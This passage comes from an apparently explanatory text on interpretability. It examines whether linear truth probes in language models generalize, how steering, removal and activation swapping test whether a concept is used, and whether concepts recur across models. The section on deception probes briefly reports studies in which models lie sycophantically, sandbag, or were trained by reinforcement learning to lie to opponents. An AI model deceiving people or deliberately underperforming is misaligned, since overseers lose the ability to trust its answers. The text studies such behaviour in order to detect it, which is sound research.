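Probes transferred much worse when the network had to compute the truth in several steps. F3 caused little trouble, probably because the network can check the two cities one by one without counting. On F4, a probe trained on F4 reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on F3 reached only 0.57. Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list and traced the drop in the F4-trained probe's score to the step from two cities to three. In arithmetic, probes trained on A1 did well on A1, worse on A2 and worse again on A3. Probes trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3.

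These results count against a universal truth direction, but the probe seems to fail for different reasons on F4 and A3. On F4, a linear probe can recover the truth fairly well, but along a different direction from the one that works for F3. On A3 there may be little to recover, since under one of the prompts even a probe trained on A3 reached only 0.59. Perhaps a model of this size can't do the sum while reading it. That would not show that it lacks a concept of truth, just as a person can have the concept without being able to check a calculation in their head. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' own answers, so we don't know how much of the failure comes from this inability. They also point out that their harder statements are longer. A researcher who tests a probe on harder statements should also ask the network to judge each one, and score the probe separately on those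 the network judges correctly.

The prompt can also change a probe's direction and how well it transfers. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for F0 to F2 became almost orthogonal to those found without the question. Transfer between tasks sometimes improved. For example, probes trained on A2 had transferred only weakly to the simple factual tasks, but with the question they averaged 0.96 on them.

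### How general is the truth direction?

The evidence for a general direction comes mostly from simple statements and larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on number comparisons in both directions ("larger than" and "smaller than") were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations with each of three fitting methods. Adding the opposite statements to the training data improved transfer, as one would expect if those statements cancel out rivals such as close association. Bürger and co-authors, who also used opposite statements, reached 94% accuracy on a test set of clear truths and lies, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

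Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that more capable networks represent truth more consistently. They set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success, but they probed each model at only one layer. For the 8B models this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so some of the failures may reflect the choice of layer.

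We also have a reason to expect a general truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts, then learned to separate true from false linearly. This separation improved its predictions of the text that followed.

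The evidence against comes mostly from studies of a slightly different question, whether the model's own answer is correct. Azizian and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes for this don't transfer from one task to another, and that mixtures of probes and tasks don't fix this. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a similar result by Orgad and co-authors, whose probes transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not between very different ones. They concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness. Neither result contradicts the finding that simple statements share a direction, but for a trainer who wants honest answers, these failures probably matter more than how probes do on translations of Spanish nouns.

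Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are right, because a network contains some directions that separate true from false in nearly every domain, some that do so in only one, and others in between. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to a science question after a supposed expert states a different one. The probes scored about 0.55 on these lies, hardly better than guessing. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

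The joint probe could succeed even if the network had no common concept, so its success doesn't establish Ying and colleagues' conclusion that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. Suppose the truth of factual statements lies along one axis, the truth of answers to experts lies along another, and neither kind of text varies along the other's axis. A probe that adds the two axes would then score perfectly on both. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, partly because steering along the general direction slightly worsened the model's factual answers.

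In one of their datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies. A perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 on this dataset, so a probe that does well both here and on ordinary facts cannot be detecting literal truth alone.

Their evidence for the narrower directions is more direct. They fitted a probe to all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until most of the shared information was gone. They then fitted probes to single domains, and each was still accurate on its own domain but near chance on the others.

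The arrangement also changed with further training. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the versions trained for chat. A transfer result for a pretrained network may therefore no longer hold after the fine-tuning that the trainer is planning.

### What cosine similarity leaves out

Near-orthogonal directions can look like proof of separate concepts, but they are weak evidence. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others, and two probes may disagree only where the data hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

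cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Cosine similarity weighted by the covariance of the test data is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted similarity is (36 − 0.64) / (36 + 0.64) = 0.97, and the probes rank the examples almost identically.

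Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The 98% figure is less surprising given that one of the two probes in each pair was trained on the test domain and is nearly always correct on it. Any probe whose scores correlate with that probe's must also do well. The measure also requires labels from the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for predicting one.

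### A good direction that the probe misses

Work on deception probes shows that a probe can fail on new data even when there is a direction that works on both the training data and the new data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was honest or deceptive. The probes had an AUROC of 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

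They then described the role-play activations by their top 100 principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most. Probes trained on the new datasets using only these components scored at least 0.87, so the components contained the information needed to classify the new data. Next, they trained a probe on role-play again but let it use only a few components, chosen by how well the resulting probe scored on labelled examples of the new data. With about 15 components, scores on held-out examples rose to 0.93 for insider trading and 0.83 for sandbagging.

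So some direction that fits the role-play labels also detects the other kinds of deception, but ordinary fitting doesn't find it. When Yoo and Skapars kept the components that the original probe weighted most, transfer did not improve. Their search uses labels from the new data, so researchers can't use it to find the right direction in advance. It also covers only one model and one training set. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer from one failed transfer that the network lacks a general concept.

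### Telling the causes of failure apart

A probe can fail on a new kind of data for at least three reasons, and two more probes help to distinguish them. The first is a new probe trained on that data, and the second is trained on several kinds of data and tested on a kind that was left out.

| Explanation | Old probe on the new data | Fresh probe | Probe tested on the kind left out |
|---|---|---|---|
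| The network has no concept of truth that covers the new data | About 0.5 | Fails | Fails |
| The network has several narrower concepts | Usually about 0.5 | Works | Fails |
| The network has a shared concept, but the old probe learned a rival | Often below 0.5, sometimes near 0 | Works | Works |

The last column is the most reliable, because a fresh probe can succeed for the wrong reason. At layer 7, for example, a probe fitted to negated statements could be detecting close association with the sign reversed. Leaving a kind of data out also avoids the objection to the joint probe of Ying and colleagues, because a sum of narrow directions would not be expected to work on a domain that contributed nothing to it. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalized robustly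 across tasks. This favours a shared concept, at least for the tasks in that collection. If the probe fails on the kind left out, the training sets may have been too few or too similar, and the researcher should add more before deciding that the concepts are separate.

A probe can score well below 0.5 even when the network has neither hidden nor lost the truth, because the probe may have learned something else that matched the truth in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example. Gemma-2-9B received a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for telling allies the bit and opponents the opposite. It learned to lie to opponents every time. A probe trained to read the true bit in conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with opponents. With allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the task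 calls for, so the probe could have learned either one. With opponents, the two are always opposite, so a probe that had learned the answer would get the true bit wrong. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation read the true bit perfectly, which shows that the bit was still there, though this probe had about twice as many examples and may have read a retained copy of the prompt instead of anything the network worked out.

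Jayabahu also compared probes fitted under different system prompts, with the network's weights unchanged. Two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with opponents. A researcher who refits the probe for every prompt or training checkpoint could easily mistake such a difference for a change in the network. Reporting one fixed probe alongside the refitted ones is safer. A fixed probe can also mislead, though. One that read the stated bit fell to 0.282 when the network had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

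No series of datasets that researchers have built so far can rule out some alternative explanations of what a probe detects. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what is commonly believed. To separate them, a researcher needs statements that most people get wrong and the network gets right, and has to know independently that the network gets them right.

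## Change the representation and see whether behaviour changes

A probe can read truth correctly on every kind of statement even if the network doesn't use that information, so the third test is to change the network's activations during a run. If the network relies on truth when it answers questions, changing its activations along the truth probe's direction should change its answers predictably.

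### Removing, adding and swapping

An activation h at one layer has a score h·v along the probe's direction v. Researchers usually change this score by removal, steering or swapping.

Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

With α = 1 the new score is 0, and with α = 0.5 it is half the old one. Steering adds the same multiple of v to every activation:

h′ = h + βv

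Swapping, also known as activation patching, takes the activation g from a second input and gives h the same score as g:

h′ = h + (g·v − h·v)v

Here is an example in two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (5, 0) and g = (1, 8):

| Intervention | Calculation | New activation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (5, 0) | 3 |
| Removal, α = 1 | (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Steering, β = 2 | (5, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
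| Swap from g | (5, 0) + (7 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) | (7.4, 3.2) | 7 |

The score along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 4 in every row. The network then runs its remaining layers on the new activation.

Removal tests necessity. If the network can no longer distinguish true answers from false ones, it needed something along v at that layer. But removal sets the score to 0. If real inputs score between 3 and 7, the later layers get a value they have never received, and that may be what causes any damage. Setting the score to its average over many inputs avoids this problem.

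Steering tests sufficiency. If adding v makes the network answer "yes" to false statements, a push along v is enough to cause that answer, though the network may ordinarily produce it some other way. Swapping also tests sufficiency, but with scores that real inputs produce. Suppose h comes from a false statement and g from a true one. If the swap changes the network's answer from "no" to "yes", the difference along v is enough to change the answer. A swap between two true statements should leave the answer unchanged.

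### Controls

Almost any large change to a network's activations will damage its answers, so a drop in accuracy means little without controls. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several controls to test whether models trained on images as well as text draw on their visual training when they reason about text alone. They defined v as the difference between a model's average representation of text and its average representation of images, then removed v at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B.

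Changing the representation should not reduce accuracy on an unrelated task. In the task "navigate", the model reads walking instructions and decides whether they lead back to the start. The model's accuracy on this task fell by 27.6 points, while its accuracy on logical expressions built from "true", "false", "and" and "or" rose by 5.6 points, a difference of 33.2 points.

Random directions of equal size should have less effect. None of 101 random directions matched the effect of v. But this control is easy to pass, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes very little. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scaled up the random removals until they changed the activations as much as removing v did. In that comparison, over layers 0 to 7, v produced a gap of 15.2 points, while the random directions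 produced an average gap of −1.9.

The effect should also appear at several strengths. Accuracy on navigate fell steadily by 24.8 points as α rose from 0 to 0.6, then changed little. Another model, Liquid, was much more sensitive. When Zhang and colleagues removed v from a block of its layers, the gap was 5.6 points at α = 0.50 and 40.0 at α = 0.55, and performance on both tasks collapsed at α = 1. When results depend this sharply on strength, it is especially important to choose the strength on separate examples, as with a probe's settings.

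The Chameleon result passes these controls, but the drop in accuracy may not come only from losing spatial information. Navigate questions have two possible answers, so a model that had only lost track of its position would guess and get about half of them right. Chameleon-7B's score fell from 42.0% to 14.4% after the removal, so the removal probably also had another effect, such as stopping the model from giving usable answers to these questions.

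### Readable properties that a network can lose

The best-known evidence that a network may not need the information a probe can read from it comes from *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They repeatedly fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property and removed its directions, as Ying and colleagues later did for truth. They stopped when a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

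| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

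Removing part of speech from BERT's representations reduced its accuracy, but removing phrase boundaries did not, even though probes read them well. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct part of speech again and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, which suggests that the removal had mostly deleted what they intended. They also tested two finer-grained properties, but had to remove 585 and 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. For the second, removing random dimensions cut accuracy to 12.3%, so the further drop to 7.1% from removing the property itself is weak evidence about grammar.

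Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, but six properties are too few to establish much, especially when the number of directions removed varied so widely. The phrase-boundary result is clearer, but it covers only BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. When BERT had to infer a hidden word, as it does in training, removing the boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removing them from the middle layers did more damage, so BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still encode them in the last layer without using them there.

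A network can also encode a concept it doesn't use, simply because the concept is present in the input. In Rane and colleagues' skin-cancer classifier, the early layers encoded the microscope artifact visible in the images, and later layers filtered it out.

### Similar probes, different effects

Zhang and colleagues more recently found the same problem in BAGEL, another model they tested, which has separate routes for understanding and generating images, both feeding one language model. When they removed v for the understanding route, performance on spatial tasks did not fall significantly more than on control tasks (the gap was −7.3 points). Yet probes worked about as well on BAGEL as on Chameleon-7B. A probe on the whole activation could tell whether the walker in a navigate question ended up ahead of the start or behind it with 82.5% accuracy in BAGEL and 84.2% in Chameleon-7B, compared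 with 67% for always guessing the more common answer.

These probes read the whole activation, but the intervention changed only v. When Zhang and colleagues probed along v alone to tell navigate questions from logical ones, accuracy was 100% in Chameleon-7B and 72.9% in BAGEL. This gap makes BAGEL's weaker response less surprising, but the comparison is doubtful because the two kinds of question use such different words that random directions can often separate them. Relative to random directions, v was more distinctive in BAGEL than in Chameleon. The safest conclusion is that good accuracy from a whole activation doesn't show which direction to change, or whether changing any single direction will have a selective effect.

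Zhang and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a direction that has a large effect but that a probe can hardly read. At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe using v distinguished navigate questions from logical ones with only 54.0% accuracy, against an average of 82.5% for random directions. Removing v at that layer cut accuracy on a task about coloured objects by 75.7 points but hardly changed accuracy on navigate. The poor probe result and the large effect therefore come from different tasks. To show that an unreadable direction matters, one would have to probe v for whatever the coloured-objects task requires.

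This layer illustrates the difference between necessity and sufficiency. Removing v was very damaging, but adding it changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses v about as fully as it can. Another possibility is that removal took the score outside its normal range. In BAGEL's generation route, where removing v did harm spatial tasks selectively, v accounted for 47 to 58% of the activations' squared length, but for no more than about 3% once the average activation was subtracted. Removal there mostly deleted a constant that all inputs shared, and little of what distinguishes them.

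### Whether steering is effective and selective

Steering is often the quickest intervention to try. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods for 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any one of them scored 0 overall.

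| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Producing it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference between averages detected concepts as well as the probe did, but was more than twice as good at producing them. A researcher whose probe direction fails to steer should therefore try other directions before deciding that the network doesn't use the concept. If the network has a high prompting score, meaning it can write about the concept when asked, weak steering is more likely due to a poor direction or a poor way of intervening than to a missing concept. Steering more strongly doesn't solve the problem, because every steering method made answers less relevant to the instruction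 as its strength increased.

Even steering that works may affect other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two language models. Most of the sparse autoencoder directions they used responded to only one of these concepts. For each concept, they took the direction that tracked it best, set its strength to five times the highest value in the training data, and used probes on the final layer to measure what had changed. The target concept usually changed as intended, but many unrelated concepts changed too.

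They measured selectivity as the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes in all the unrelated labels. The averages ran from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. Because the sum covers many labels, the score can be low even when each one moves much less than the target. Positive sentiment has eight unrelated labels, so a selectivity of 0.3 means that each moved, on average, about 0.4 times as far as the target. That is still a lot for a trainer who wants to change honesty and leave politeness alone. Steering along two directions at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the interference did not come from interactions between directions.

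The extreme strength of the intervention and the use of probes to measure its effect may both have exaggerated the spillover. Still, changing a direction that responds only to truth may also affect plausibility, so a researcher should measure both in the network's answers.

### When nothing changes

If removing a concept doesn't change behaviour, the network may not use the concept, or something else may make up for the loss. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and co-authors in which later, normally inactive parts of a language model took over when an earlier part was disabled. Later layers can also rebuild what a researcher has removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes for it on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. To guard against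 this, the researcher can repeat the removal at every later layer and check with a fresh probe that the concept hasn't come back.

An intervention may also have no effect because the researcher changed the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues first found no effect in Chameleon-30B at any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They had calculated v without passing real images through the model. When they recalculated it from photographs, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.6 with the old ones, and removing it cut accuracy by 33.6 points on navigate and 0.4 points on logical expressions. Before this correction, a reader might well have concluded that the larger model had stopped using the concept.

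### When the wrong change works

Makelov and colleagues show how a swap can succeed along a direction that plays no part in the network's normal operation. Their smallest example turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and calculates its output as

0 × (first entry) + 2 × (second entry) + 1 × (third entry)

The output is always x, and the information travels through the third entry. The first entry has no effect, and the second is always 0. Swapping along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which ignores the third entry, from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received a 5. The first entry supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the swap moved that difference into the second entry, a pathway that had been dormant.

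Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something to someone, and should complete the sentence with "Mary". They searched one layer's activations for a direction that carries the order of the names. Swapping only the component along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while swapping the layer's whole activation increased the preference by 8%. It is a warning sign when swapping part of an activation has more effect than swapping all of it. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same check on a direction in the model's main stream of activations changed the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything above 100% reverses the preference.

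*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) denies that any of this is an illusion. It treats the results as a fact about how networks represent information, and argues that the check rejects good directions too. In the small example, the reply applies the check to the third entry, which carries the signal, and gets an output of 1.8 instead of 5. That figure depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than a unit vector. Restoring it to unit length gives 5, but the suspicious direction then gives 5 as well, because trimming turns both into multiples of (0, 2, 1). So the check can't tell the two apart in the small example, as the reply suspects, though not for the reason it gives. In GPT-2 the check does distinguish between them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that swapping along the suspicious direction changed the model's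 answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large partial shift matters because several components may contribute to one answer. For a trainer, whether to call this an illusion matters less than the comparison with the whole layer, which takes little compute and would have given reason for suspicion.

A more general danger is letting the search for a representation become too flexible. Some researchers transform the activation with a learned, reversible function, swap some of the transformed numbers, and transform the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the function can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. On the task with Mary and John, they achieved 100% success in swaps on language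 models with random weights, which can't do the task, because the function had learned to do the task itself. As the language models were trained, simpler functions were enough, so the complexity required may be informative, much as description length is for probes.

Restricting the search to linear directions rules out the extreme case, but the direction in GPT-2 was linear and was still misleading. A search for whatever changes the output will find a dormant pathway if there is one. A probe's direction is less likely to succeed by accident, because the researcher chose it without looking at the output. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a useful control in either case.

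### Present use and later training

Someone who steers a model along a direction for a character trait may care only that the output changes, but a trainer needs to know more, because fine-tuning will alter the connections between the network's concepts and its output. Zhang and colleagues give some evidence on how such connections change. When they took a direction from Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B, they found a gap of 18.5 points between spatial and control tasks. The text-only model therefore already depended on that direction, and training on images seems to have built on this. Chameleon's direction had hardly any effect in LLaMA-7B, so they conclude that training can also introduce a dependence. That inference is weaker, because LLaMA may encode the same thing along another direction.

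It seems reasonable, then, to count present use in a concept's favour. But a rival may be in use as well, so the researcher should run the same interventions for plausibility, on statements where truth and plausibility differ. Even a clear lead for truth may not last. Suppose that a network's answer depends on the sum

(weight for truth) × (truth score) + (weight for plausibility) × (plausibility score)

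and that the truth score is always 1 or −1, while the plausibility score is always 2 or −2. If the weights start at 3 and 1, truth contributes 3 and plausibility 2, so truth decides the answer whenever they disagree. Now fine-tune only the weights, on ambiguous data, where the two scores always have the same sign. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its score, so plausibility's weight grows twice as fast. By the time truth's weight has risen from 3 to 4, plausibility's has risen from 1 to 3. Truth then contributes 4 and plausibility 6, and the network follows plausibility when they disagree. If both scores had been the same size, truth would have kept its lead.

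The sum is only a rough guide, because real fine-tuning also changes the scores and researchers can intervene on the activations while it runs. In the sum, the outcome depends on how strongly the network uses each concept at the start and how large a signal each concept provides. Interventions help measure this initial use, provided the researcher also intervenes on the rival concept.

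## Check whether the concept recurs in other seeds and architectures

The first three tests examine one network, so a concept that passes them may still be an accident of that network's starting weights or the order of its training data. Wentworth claims that learners of many designs arrive at the same concepts. To test this claim for the concept of truth, a researcher looks for that concept in networks trained from other seeds, then in networks with other architectures.

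The overall similarity between two networks' activation spaces can be high when only one network encodes the concept and low when both do, although people often cite it as evidence that a concept recurs. Suppose network A's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, topic with a variance of 99 and truth with a variance of 1. Network B encodes topic in the same way but doesn't encode truth. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score, is 0.99995 out of 1 for this pair. Now suppose both networks encode truth with a variance of 1, and the rest of their activations, with a variance of 99, have nothing in common. CKA is then about 0.0001, though a truth probe would work perfectly in both.

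### Fit the same probe in every seed

The researcher fits the same probe in each of several seeds, using the same statements and data splits. For small models this takes little compute because van der Wal and colleagues have published all their runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. They fitted probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, and recorded the scores and codelengths. Both measures changed in much the same way during training in every seed.

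Similar scores don't show that the probes learned the same thing, so the researcher should also compare their errors. Suppose the probes from two seeds are each right on 90% of statements. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of statements. Cohen's κ measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

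An agreement of 91% would give a κ of 0.5, and identical errors a κ of 1. The shared errors are worth reading. If the probes in all ten seeds fail on the statements where truth and plausibility differ, then the concept that recurs is plausibility. (Wrong labels also produce shared errors, so the researcher should check those first.)

Van der Wal and colleagues calculated κ for the models' own answers to multiple-choice questions and found only about 0.5 between models of the same size trained from different seeds. With four options and a chance agreement of 25%, that means two such models gave the same answer to about 62.5% of questions. Networks with similar accuracy and probe scores can evidently behave quite differently.

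Two of their ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in training error and ended with unusual accuracy, so if a concept is missing from one seed, the researcher should check whether that run went wrong. Most of the models in which researchers have found a general truth direction are also much larger than these, so failing to find truth in these seeds would tell us little about a model with 70 billion weights.

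### Carry the probe into another network

A more demanding check is to fit a probe in network A and use it in network B without any labelled examples there. The researcher can't just copy the probe's weights, even between two seeds of one architecture, because each network has its own coordinates. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain why in *From Plato to Aristotle*. If a network computes its output as Wh from an activation h, then replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, for any invertible matrix V. The task therefore doesn't determine the coordinates, and two runs may differ by such a matrix.

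Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by fitting a linear map between the two spaces:

h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b

They fitted it on 12,800 neutral texts, with no labels for the concept, and fitted a second map M_BA in the opposite direction. A steering direction is a displacement, so it goes forward through M_AB. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so it needs the reverse map. Writing A's activation in terms of B's gives

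w·h_A ≈ w·(M_BA h_B + b′) = (M_BAᵀ w)·h_B + constant

and M_BAᵀw is the probe to use in B. For example, suppose B doubles the first entry of A's activation and keeps the second. The probe (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.3, 0.8), which gives B's activation (10, 0) a score of 3, the same as A's activation (5, 0) had. The steering direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8). Used as a probe by mistake, this would give a score of 12.

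Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three instruction-tuned models from different families (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They measured the share of the target model's own probe performance that the transferred probe kept, using AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. For example, if the target model's own probe scores 0.97 and the transferred probe scores 0.90, the share is 0.40 / 0.47, or 85%. Across the twelve combinations of concept and ordered pair of models, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91%. Transferred steering directions kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, a smaller share than the probes kept in eleven of the twelve combinations.

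So these models seem more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in how it can be changed. The maps may account for part of this difference, because they explained 48 to 70% of the variance in B's activations on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about the concepts.

The truthfulness result is good evidence that whatever the probe reads in one model is also present in the others, but it doesn't establish what that is. If A's probe reads plausibility, the map carries over plausibility. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related objection that similarity scores based on covariance can't resolve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A mental state that occurs in response to horses and also to cows seen at dusk could represent horses or horses-or-cows-at-dusk. The researcher should therefore also carry over a probe for the rival concept, such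 as plausibility. It would also help to carry over a probe for arbitrary labels, such as Hewitt and Liang's random tags. If B's activations are enough to rebuild most of A's, almost any probe will still work after it is carried over, and a good result for truth means less.

Other studies have carried concepts of different kinds:

- *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate in Pythia-160M as one trained there. Directions that switch the language of a model's replies transferred well between two Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others.
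- *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used models trained separately on different languages. A single rotation, fitted on translated sentences, carried facts such as a country's capital between them, with most of the effect of a swap within one model.
- *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) carried vectors for individual words between 56 pairs of language models from different families. In late layers, a rotated vector favoured the right word over 2,500 candidates in about 97 to 99.5% of cases.

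These are strong results, but any competent language model has to represent words and capitals to predict text, and it is less obvious that it has to represent honesty. The results for more abstract concepts are mixed. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly, then applied them to other models. On those models the probes were 66% accurate, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probes used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the problems chosen. A model's own correctness is close to the concept that a trainer who wants honest answers would need, though it differs from the truth of a statement.

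### Two measures for whole spaces

Measures of whole-space similarity are popular partly because they need no labels. The two most common measures start from n inputs that each network has processed.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network's activation space and calculates the share that the two networks have in common:

overlap = (1/nk) Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)|

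where Nₖᴬ(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in network A. CKA uses the sizes of the activations as well as the identities of neighbours. Put A's activations in a matrix X and B's in a matrix Y, with one row per input, and subtract each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either space leaves CKA unchanged. If each activation is a single number, CKA is just the squared correlation between the two lists.

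In this invented example, three networks each give one number to three statements about cities and three about sums:

| Statement | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| City 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| City 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sum 2 | 21 | 21 | 23 |
| Sum 3 | 23 | 200 | 21 |

With k = 1, A and B have an overlap of 1, because every statement has the same nearest neighbour in both. Their CKA is only 0.38, because one sum in B is very far from everything else. A and C have an overlap of 0 but a CKA of 0.97, because both have a large gap between cities and sums, but no statement has the same nearest neighbour within its group.

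Even unrelated networks score above zero on both measures. If we shuffle B's inputs so that they no longer correspond to A's, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs. The expected CKA is √(d_A d_B)/(n − 1), where d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the two sets of activations vary. If both are 200, two unrelated networks will score about 0.20 on 1,024 inputs. Wider networks can therefore have a higher CKA even when their representations are no more alike.

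### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about whole representation spaces, that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had activations more similar to each other's. The better a language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled vision models' representations of the matching pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks converge because few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

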